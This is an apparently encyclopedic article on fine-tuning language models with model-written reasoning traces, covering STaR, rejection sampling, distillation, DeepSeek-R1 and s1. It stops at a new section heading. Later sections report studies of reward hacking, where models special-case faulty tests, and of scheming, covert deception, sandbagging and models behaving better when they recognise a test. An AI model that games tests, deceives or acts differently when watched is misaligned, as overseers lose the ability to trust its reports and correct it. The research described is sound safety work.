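# Supervised fine-tuning on model-generated reasoning: STaR, rejection sampling and distillation

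## What supervised fine-tuning is, and how models came to write its data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on examples of the output its developers want. Each example pairs a prompt with a target text, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the target texts. The method has been a standard step in building chatbots since 2022. People wrote most of the target texts at first, but models now write most of them, and the targets often contain pages of step-by-step reasoning as well as an answer. The name has stayed the same, which causes problems in AI safety research because people there often infer from a training method's name what behavior it should produce.

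Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a pretrained model. A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages after pretraining, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A pretrained model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on web pages. After fine-tuning, the model answers "Paris".

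A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model generates before its final answer. For the question "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 4 eggs break. How many unbroken eggs are left?", a short trace would be "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32", followed by the answer, 32. Traces for competition problems can be thousands of tokens long and include false starts and corrections.

### The loss

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the target. SFT minimizes this quantity, the loss:

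L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to T

Here p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to target token yₜ, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target. Suppose a target has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.30. If training raises the last probability to 0.5, the product doubles and the loss falls to about 1.61.

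SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, as Lambert points out, but the data and a few settings differ. Developers usually mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions. They also use a lower learning rate. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

The formula has no term for who wrote the target. The training code treats y the same way whether it was written by a contractor, generated by a larger model or generated earlier by the same model. The formula has no term for quality either, so training raises the probability of a wrong solution in the dataset just as it does for a right one. Any quality control has to happen earlier, when someone decides which texts to include. For texts sampled from a model, the test used to decide this is called the filter. For reasoning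 traces, the filter is usually a check that the final answer matches a known correct one, so a trace with a bad argument passes if its answer happens to be right.

When one model writes traces for another, the writer is the teacher and the model in training is the student. SFT on the teacher's traces is called reasoning distillation. In *Lecture 7* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert derives the link between distillation and SFT. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities over every possible output, but that requires a sum with too many terms to compute. In practice, the teacher generates one likely output, which is treated as having all of the teacher's probability. This leaves only one term of the sum, which is the SFT loss L.

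Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own samples. A program or a second model scores each sample, and training makes that sample more or less probable according to its score. Developers have to supply a way to score samples but don't have to supply target text.

Two more terms, "on-policy" and "off-policy", come from RL, where the model being trained is called the "policy". Training is on-policy when the samples come from the model's current version, and off-policy when they come from an earlier version or from another model.

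### Labelers, and samples rated 7/7

The SFT stage that most people had in mind in 2022 was the one in InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used family of instruction-following models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote the target texts. There were about 13,000 training prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and the rest written by the contractors. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers for 16 passes through the data. The model's loss on held-out demonstrations showed that it was overfitting after the first pass, but further passes still improved the ratings that people gave its answers.

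In the InstructGPT paper, the SFT data came from people, and model-written text was used only in the later stages. Labelers ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. OpenAI then used an RL algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) to train the fine-tuned model to earn high reward scores. This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

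In 2022, OpenAI offered customers a model, text-davinci-002, whose SFT data was partly written by models. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the model's entry from an index that OpenAI later published for researchers. The entry gives the training method as "FeedME", which was SFT on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

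The label "FeedME" was used loosely. *SuperHF* (2023) expands it as "feedback made easy" and credits it to the InstructGPT paper, whose SFT stage used only demonstrations. *SuperHF* instead trained its FeedME model on the preferred response in each of 49,516 pairs.

Few people outside OpenAI knew any of this at the time. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for customers and presented RLHF as the core technique. A footnote added that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method", which a later publication would describe.

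Few people noticed the footnote. In 2022, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish early work, described "mode collapse" in text-davinci-002: the model kept giving nearly the same answer where one would expect variety. The author attributed this to RLHF in the title and discussed the finding with dozens of people over several months, none of whom questioned that the model had been trained with RLHF. Several well-placed sources then told the author that it had not. The author changed the title and published a correction, and OpenAI soon confirmed in its index that the sources were right. The next model, text-davinci-003, was the one trained with PPO against a reward model.

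The observations still held, but the main example no longer supported the explanation, because the model showing the narrowness that readers had attributed to RL had been trained by SFT. The author still thought, based on evidence from other models, that RLHF could cause such collapse too.

The corrected label did not settle the cause either. Commenters asked which models had written the samples rated 7/7. Jan Leike, a lead of OpenAI's alignment team, answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had been through RLHF, SFT may have passed on a behavior that RL had produced, and "RLHF did it" would have been roughly right, though indirectly. Checking this would have required the history of the samples, which OpenAI had not published.

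### When the separate name fell away

In research on mathematical reasoning, "SFT" kept its older sense of training on human-written solutions a little longer. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2023) uses the term only for training on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To get more data without more human effort, Yuan and colleagues had the fine-tuned model generate up to 100 solutions per question, discarded those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the pretrained model afresh on these solutions together with the human ones, and called the method rejection sampling fine-tuning. Their results compare it with SFT as a rival method, although both minimize the same loss and differ only in the dataset.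 STaR, a method from 2022, had already repeated a similar cycle several times, sampling in each round from the model trained in the previous one. The general term for such a loop is expert iteration.

By 2025 people had mostly stopped making the distinction. The s1 paper, which describes fine-tuning a model on a small set of another model's traces, simply calls the method SFT.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning model, uses "supervised" for training on both human-written and model-generated data. Appendix A.2, on conventional training methods, describes SFT as learning from people. It notes that curating the data is laborious and that human-provided responses often leave out reflection and verification, which a reasoning model needs. For this reason, DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, by RL alone. Another appendix, "800K Supervised Data", describes the data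 for the SFT stage of R1 itself. About 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples are reasoning traces, sampled from a version of the model that had already been through RL and kept only if the answer was correct. The rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took some of these from the SFT data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and for some tasks prompted V3 to add a chain of reasoning. People mainly checked the data, but they also wrote some of it for tasks with no reliable automatic score.

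The complaint in A.2 is about solutions written by people, and it has little force against data like this. In the sample traces that DeepSeek printed, the model often stops, flags a result as possibly wrong and goes back over the steps, which is what DeepSeek found missing from the human solutions. DeepSeek does not object to SFT itself and relies on it a few pages later.

The size of the datasets also shows that models must be writing them. Lambert lists Stanford Alpaca, an early chat dataset from 2023, at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average rose from about 200 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000, and a team of 40 contractors could not write that much text. Lambert judges that synthetic text "has largely won" for SFT data, though companies still prize human preference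 data.

In 2026, the term "SFT" is used for two different stages in the training of a single model. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, compared the published recipes of that year. Many still begin with a general round of SFT, much as InstructGPT did. Some use SFT again after RL, to combine the skills of several specialist models into one. The recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, has three specialist runs of RL, then a stage that Lambert and Timbers call "trace-distillation SFT", then a final run of RL. DeepSeek used a similar order for V3.2 in December 2025, with six specialists. Other developers merge their specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teachers score it token by token.

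Manuals still use the term in its 2022 sense. OpenAI's guide for customers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a method that "often uses human-generated" answers. The guide also explains how to collect a large model's responses, keep those that meet the user's criteria and train a smaller model on them.

### Two meanings of "RFT"

Yuan and colleagues abbreviated rejection sampling fine-tuning to "RFT", but OpenAI uses the same abbreviation for reinforcement fine-tuning, a form of RL. The two methods are easy to confuse in a paper that never spells it out. *Model-Maxxing*, an OpenAI workshop (Bigio, 2025), taught reinforcement fine-tuning as an alternative to SFT. In this method, a grader scores each of the model's answers, and the scores guide training. A guide from OpenAI (2025) combines a strict grader, which gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, with a softer one that measures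 partial overlap, because a model may answer "gouty arthritis" where the reference answer is "gout". Rejection sampling can use partial scores only by applying a cutoff, since each answer is either included in the dataset or left out.

The table sets them beside the other methods.

| Method | Who writes the text | Filter | Does the loop repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations (InstructGPT) | Human labelers | No model samples to filter; OpenAI screened the labelers | No |
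| FeedME (text-davinci-002) | Human labelers and earlier models | A 7/7 rating, for the model samples | Not public |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The model itself, after a first round of SFT | Correct final answer, often with other checks | Usually one round |
| STaR | The model itself | Correct final answer | Yes |
| Reasoning distillation | A teacher model | Varies; often a correct final answer | Usually not |
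| Reinforcement fine-tuning | The model as it currently is | None; a grader's score weights each sample | Yes, throughout training |

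## Training a model on its own correct reasoning

In 2022, developers had two main ways to get a language model to reason step by step. They could pay people to write thousands of reasoning traces, which was expensive, or put a few worked examples in the prompt, which was cheap but usually less accurate than fine-tuning on plain question-and-answer pairs. Many datasets had thousands of questions with correct answers but no reasoning. STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner") uses the model itself to write the missing reasoning.

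### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and ran this loop:

1. Put about ten questions with example traces in the prompt, followed by a question from the training set. The model continues the pattern with one trace and an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the answer key. Keep the trace if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. Keep the new trace if it ends in that answer, and delete the hint from the prompt before training.
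4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the traces kept in this round.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

Step 3 is called rationalization. Without it, a question that the model fails adds nothing to the training data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model then only has to explain why a grocery cart fits. The hint is removed from the training data, which leaves the question and the explanation, as though the model had found the answer unaided.

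In step 4, Zelikman and colleagues restart training from the original model each time to avoid overfitting, so only the traces carry over from the previous round, not the weights.

They tested the loop on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on the GSM8K word problems.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, example traces in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
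| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | – |

On CommonsenseQA, the loop made GPT-J almost as accurate as a much larger model. It also used fewer questions than fine-tuning on answers, because only 86.7% of the training questions ever yielded a usable trace. On GSM8K, accuracy nearly doubled but stayed low, and rationalization barely helped because hints produced traces for only 0.5% of the training questions.

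Rationalization made the most visible difference in a third task, adding two numbers of up to five digits. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After one round with hints, it got 32% right. The model improved on several lengths at once with hints, whereas without them it did poorly at each length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. Overall accuracy with hints reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

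The loop needs a model that can already solve some of the questions by reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues also tried GPT-2, an older and smaller model, but the loop could not start even on addition.

### Where the loop comes from

STaR was based on expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The "apprentice" was a neural network that chose a move without looking ahead, and the "expert" was a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. In every round, the apprentice played games against itself, the expert searched for good moves in positions from those games, and a new apprentice learned to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guided the expert's next search toward promising moves.

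The last step also improves the expert. In a preliminary test, a network trained to imitate a plain tree search played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of games against the plain one. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The final system started with no knowledge of good play and defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

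STaR replaces the expert with an answer key, which never improves. Zelikman and colleagues point this out, and add that they train no value function, a network that estimates how good a position is. A tree search can also find a better move than the apprentice would have played, whereas an answer key can only be used to accept or reject what the model has already written. This difference matters more for what the model can learn. Rationalization partly makes up for it, because a model reasons somewhat better with the answer in its prompt.

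### More samples, one round

Yuan and colleagues ran rejection sampling fine-tuning on LLaMA models in a single round, without hints. They started from a model already fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions, sampled many solutions (k per question), and removed duplicates and solutions with wrong answers. Order mattered when comparing equations to find duplicates, so 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different.

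With 100 samples per question (k = 100), LLaMA-7B produced about 53 correct solutions per question, but only 5.25 distinct ones. Training on the distinct solutions raised its test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Keeping the duplicates gave similar accuracy and took much longer to train, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the gain depended on the number of distinct solutions. Doubling the samples from 50 to 100 raised that number only from 3.94 to 5.25.

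The largest model Yuan and colleagues sampled from, with 33 billion parameters, scored 54.6% before training on its own correct solutions and 54.5% after. It got about 89 of every 100 samples right, more than any smaller model, but the correct samples contained only 2.78 distinct solutions per question on average. They attribute this to overfitting, since the model had largely memorized the human solutions and kept reproducing them.

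Pooling solutions from several models gave more varied training data. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% when trained on the combined output of four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The 33B model rose to 57.9% on a pool that also included its own samples, so it still had room to improve but had lacked varied data. More than half of LLaMA-7B's total gain appeared only with the pooled data, so its result is partly due to distillation.

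Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more samples at a higher temperature, a setting that makes output more random, made STaR's models worse. More traces reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and on addition the written steps became meaningless. Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, one of the settings that had failed for STaR. But their model had already learned from human solutions, those solutions stayed in the training set, and a program checked the arithmetic in each sample. They also ran only one round, so errors could not build up over successive rounds. Any of these factors could explain why the results differed.

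### Good traces that fail

A filter on the final answer can accept bad traces, and it can also reject good ones if the answer key is wrong or the program that extracts the answer misreads it. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the traces that such a filter had rejected. They generated traces with Qwen3-8B and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assign each rejected trace a single error category. Of 3,660 rejected math traces, Gemini attributed 2,599 (71%) to evaluation errors, meaning a wrong answer key or a misread answer. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the share was 23%, and the most common category was faulty logic.

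These counts are rough because a model assigned the labels, but they complicate the paper's main result that rejected traces can make better training data than accepted ones. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on math tests whether it trained on accepted or rejected math traces. On general reasoning tests, it averaged 51.4% after training on the accepted traces and 66.2% after the rejected ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this gain to the variety of errors in the rejected traces, which they think discourages overfitting. But if Gemini's labels are even roughly right, the experiment compared two sets of mostly sound math reasoning. The advantage outside the training subject was also much smaller for the MMLU traces, where more of the failures were real, although the tests differed as well.

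Real failed attempts can also be useful training data if the text presents them as failures. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) built training examples that contain one or more wrong attempts, each followed by a short remark that something went wrong, and then a correct solution. With 100,000 examples, this method raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark to 51.4%, compared with 48.5% for ordinary rejection sampling using the same questions and correct traces.

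### Bad traces that pass

The opposite error is keeping a trace that reaches the right answer by luck. Suppose a model can work out 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses on the other 60. With five options per question, one guess in five is right, so 12 pass. The filter keeps 52 traces, and 12 of them (23%) contain reasoning that does not support the answer. With two options, 30 guesses pass, so 30 of the 70 kept traces (43%) are lucky. If the answer is a free-form number, as in GSM8K, almost no blind guesses pass.

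A weaker model produces a higher proportion of lucky traces. If it can work out only 10 of the 100 five-option questions and guesses the rest, 28 traces are kept, and 18 of them are correct guesses. Training on that set mostly teaches the model to write something plausible before a guess.

Sampling more traces per question can make the problem worse. Suppose the first model tries each five-option question ten times, and the developer keeps one passing trace per question. Ten independent guesses include at least one right answer 89% of the time, so about 54 of the 60 questions that the model cannot solve would enter the dataset with a lucky trace, alongside the 40 that it solved properly.

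CommonsenseQA questions have five options, and Zelikman and colleagues note that simple tricks, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% right without reasoning. Their appendix includes traces that passed the filter despite poor arguments. A common type consists only of two claims, that the answer must have some property named in the question and that the chosen option has it. Rationalized traces are especially prone to poor arguments, because the prompt already contains the answer and the model can copy it even if its reasoning is bad. Still, the traces seem to have improved overall. Where GPT-J had the right answer both before and after STaR, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later trace higher. Zelikman and colleagues left open the problem of filtering out bad reasoning on tasks with few options.

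Studying the filter's verdicts more closely does not reveal which accepted answers are really correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this for RL in which an automatic checker supplies the score, even given a full record of training that includes every sample and verdict. Finding out requires another source of information, such as a person reading the traces or a second, independent check.

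### A clean dataset that taught cheating

The problem with lucky traces is that they reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that filtered data can also teach a behavior the filter was meant to exclude. They found this with reward hacking, which means satisfying a test or score without doing the intended task.

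GPT-4o-mini received simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails that test, but the model can hack it by adding a special case to the code. A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.

Azarbal and colleagues then removed the hacks. They drew ten samples per problem, used a second model to identify the honest ones, and checked the results by hand, which caught two or three hacks that the second model had missed. The final dataset had 146 honest solutions. They deleted the system prompt that encouraged hacking, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

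The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the baseline. Training on the same honest solutions with the system prompt left in place made hacking less common, as one would expect.

The traces are the likely cause. The model mentions the test cases in half of them and states an intention to pass them in 32%. In one trace, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers. The model notices that a test expects 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, and considers adding a condition to get around this, but writes the correct function. The filter checks only the function, but the SFT loss covers every token, so training also makes the model more likely to think about working around tests. Because the training data omits the system prompt, the model learns to do this without being asked. At test time, these thoughts sometimes lead to a hack.

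Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a similar model's outputs even though the trait isn't obvious in the text. To check, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the system prompt kept, so the effect does not depend entirely on the data coming from the same model.

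The evidence is limited to one small coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Commenters suggested training on the code without the reasoning to test directly whether the reasoning causes the effect, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable. They also doubt that this mechanism explains the reward hacking seen in leading models. The experiment does show that filtering answers perfectly does not guarantee that the trained model will behave as those answers do.

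STaR's rationalization has the same structure. The model writes text under one prompt and is trained on it under another, and the text retains some of what the first prompt contained. In a follow-up, Azarbal describes using this to reduce misbehavior during RL, by generating responses under prompts that discourage misbehavior and training on them under more permissive prompts.

### The same device used for safety

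*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught safety rules to o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI began with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related request, it put the relevant part of its written policy in the system prompt, and the model wrote a trace that discussed the policy before answering. A reward model with access to the policy scored the results, and OpenAI dropped the poor ones. It then deleted the policy from the prompts and ran SFT on the remaining examples, so that the model learned to recall the rules and reason about them without having them in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI ran a round of RL with the same reward model.

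In one example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask how a website can take payments that the police cannot trace. In its reasoning trace, the model decodes the message, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that it should refuse.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google, while refusing fewer harmless requests. These results reflect SFT, RL and o1's general reasoning ability, so they do not measure how much the filtered traces contributed.

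In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported a harder test of the method, applying it to two later models, o3 and o4-mini, with a short set of rules against deception. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests models for such behavior, to measure how often the models took covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Across more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

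On conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell by much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI does not fully understand why, but possibly the trained models more often recognized that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the traces, and rarer when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only when the models recognize a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) likewise reports that the training significantly reduced covert behavior but did not eliminate it.

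Later training may also undo part of the effect. A draft section quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming*, describes giving o4-mini further capability training after it had learned the rules. In one test, cases of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) rose from 0 to 14 out of 600. The researchers left this section out of the final paper because they had not had time to validate it to the standard they wanted.

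## Training a model on another model's reasoning

A stronger teacher can write traces for questions that the student can't solve, which makes reasoning distillation a cheap way to build a capable reasoning model. The distinction between a model's own traces and a teacher's is often unclear in practice. DeepSeek-R1's training run, for example, used outputs from a sibling model, a chat model and an earlier version of itself.

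### Who wrote the data for R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the model's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

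To train R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and began with a small round of SFT. This round is called a cold start because it gives RL a usable starting model. DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of thousands of questions and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, cleaned up the traces and translated mixed-language ones into the language of the question.

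DeepSeek rewrote the reasoning mostly for commercial reasons. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, users find reasoning more engaging in the first person, and R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the company's design choices.

The table gives the scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

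| Stage | Who wrote the training text | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL alone | The model itself | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Cold start: SFT | R1-Zero, partly rewritten by annotators and V3 | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| First RL stage | The model itself | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Second SFT stage | The model from the previous stage (about 600,000 examples); V3 and other sources (about 200,000) | 78.1% | 78.1% |
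| Second RL stage: R1 | The model itself | 79.8% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek attributes the low AIME score after the cold start to the small dataset. But the cold start began from V3-Base, which scored 15.6% before R1-Zero's RL training. From that baseline, fine-tuning on a few thousand traces produced about 70% of the improvement that took R1-Zero 10,400 RL steps, though the traces existed only because of that RL.

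The full dataset for the second SFT stage averages 5,355 tokens per example and totals about 4.3 billion tokens. For this stage, DeepSeek-V3 graded some of the answers that a simple program could not check. V3 also picked the preferred answers used to train the reward model for helpfulness, a job human labelers had done for InstructGPT. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

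R1 scored only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and worse on two other tests: 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1% on a Chinese math olympiad, and 71.5% against 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The later training stages mainly improved readability, instruction following and programming.

### Six students trained by SFT alone

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples. It expected RL to improve these models substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself. According to one appendix, the examples were generated with R1. But according to the appendix on the data, the reasoning examples came from the model from the first RL stage, so R1 and its "distilled" students largely learned from the same text.

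| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 38.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
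| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at math but did much worse than either model on science questions and programming. The choice of student also mattered, since the 70B Llama did no better on AIME than a Qwen model less than half its size.

### A thousand examples

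Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest recipe that would produce a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, just over half of them from one collection of math problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They then reduced the set in three steps:

1. **Quality.** They dropped failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. From these they took 384 examples from trusted sources directly into the final set.
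2. **Difficulty.** They removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve. This left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by subject. The researchers repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favoring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples from 50 subjects.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and its MATH-500 score from 84.0% to 92.6%.

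A technique called budget forcing raised the AIME score further, to 56.7%, without more training. A reasoning model normally ends its trace with a special marker. To make it reason longer, a program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to end its trace. After the added "Wait", it rereads the word and finds three. The program can also insert the marker early to cut a trace short. Accuracy stopped rising after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often made the model repeat itself.

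In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that methods of this kind use all the extra computation on one line of reasoning, so an early mistake can be corrected only by the model's later reasoning. They also argue that a score measures the whole system, including the prompt and the stopping rule. By that standard, the 50.0% score is attributable to SFT and the 56.7% score to SFT combined with budget forcing.

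### What 30 problems can show

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the gain from budget forcing was two problems. If the 30 problems are a random sample of similar ones, 15 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy from about 32% to 68%. The starting model's accuracy is also uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 26.7%, while *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.7% for the same model on the same problems.

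To test how s1's data was chosen, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on other sets of examples. A model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%, and one trained on examples chosen only for diversity scored 26.7%. A model trained on all 59,000 examples scored 53.3% and took 394 GPU-hours to train. They conclude that careful selection is essential and that the full set offers no substantial gain over the selected data.

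The first conclusion has some support. The diversity-only set was clearly worse than the selected set, with a 95% interval of 10 to 40 points below it. On the larger MATH-500 test, the random set scored 90.6% and the selected set 93.0%, and the interval for the difference just reaches zero. The second conclusion is weaker. The interval for the full set runs from 13.3 points worse than the selected set to 20 points better, so the extra 58,000 examples may have helped a great deal or done some harm.

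### Half the answers were wrong

Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 53.6% of the 1,000 traces in s1's final training set as correct. The answer filter used in STaR and for R1 would have removed the other 464. Muennighoff and colleagues kept them because they wanted the student model to learn the reasoning process, even from traces that reached a wrong answer.

Some of those 464 traces may have been correct. The difficulty step favors questions with an error in the answer key, because a model that solves such a question correctly gets marked wrong. Tian and colleagues attributed most of the rejected math traces in their own data to a wrong answer key or a misread answer.

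Li and colleagues tested the filter more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen reasoning model. They repeated the training with the same number of wrong traces, and with damaged versions of the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on four math tests.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% |
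| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Training on correct traces instead of wrong ones added 3.2 points, a third of the total gain, and most of that difference came from three AIME problems. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain. More than 92% of responses from the model trained on shuffled steps began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Li and colleagues conclude that a student learns from the structure of the traces and that their content matters little.

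The digit experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears in its place 37% of the time, and each wrong digit only 7% of the time, so a student can learn that the right digit is the most likely one. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and there is no arithmetic left to learn, which would explain the drop to 2.7%. The student may have averaged out the errors while still learning from the content. Similarly, a trace with a wrong final answer can be mostly sound.

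Students don't seem to need every step of a trace. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) took long DeepSeek-R1 traces from a follow-up to the s1 dataset and removed part of the middle. The student's average on three tests rose slightly, from 73.5% to 75.2%. Keeping only the end of the traces lowered it to 71.8%. Much of the middle consists of repeated checks and detours, and a student can apparently do without some of them if the traces keep the start and end of the solution.

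### Whether the ability was already there

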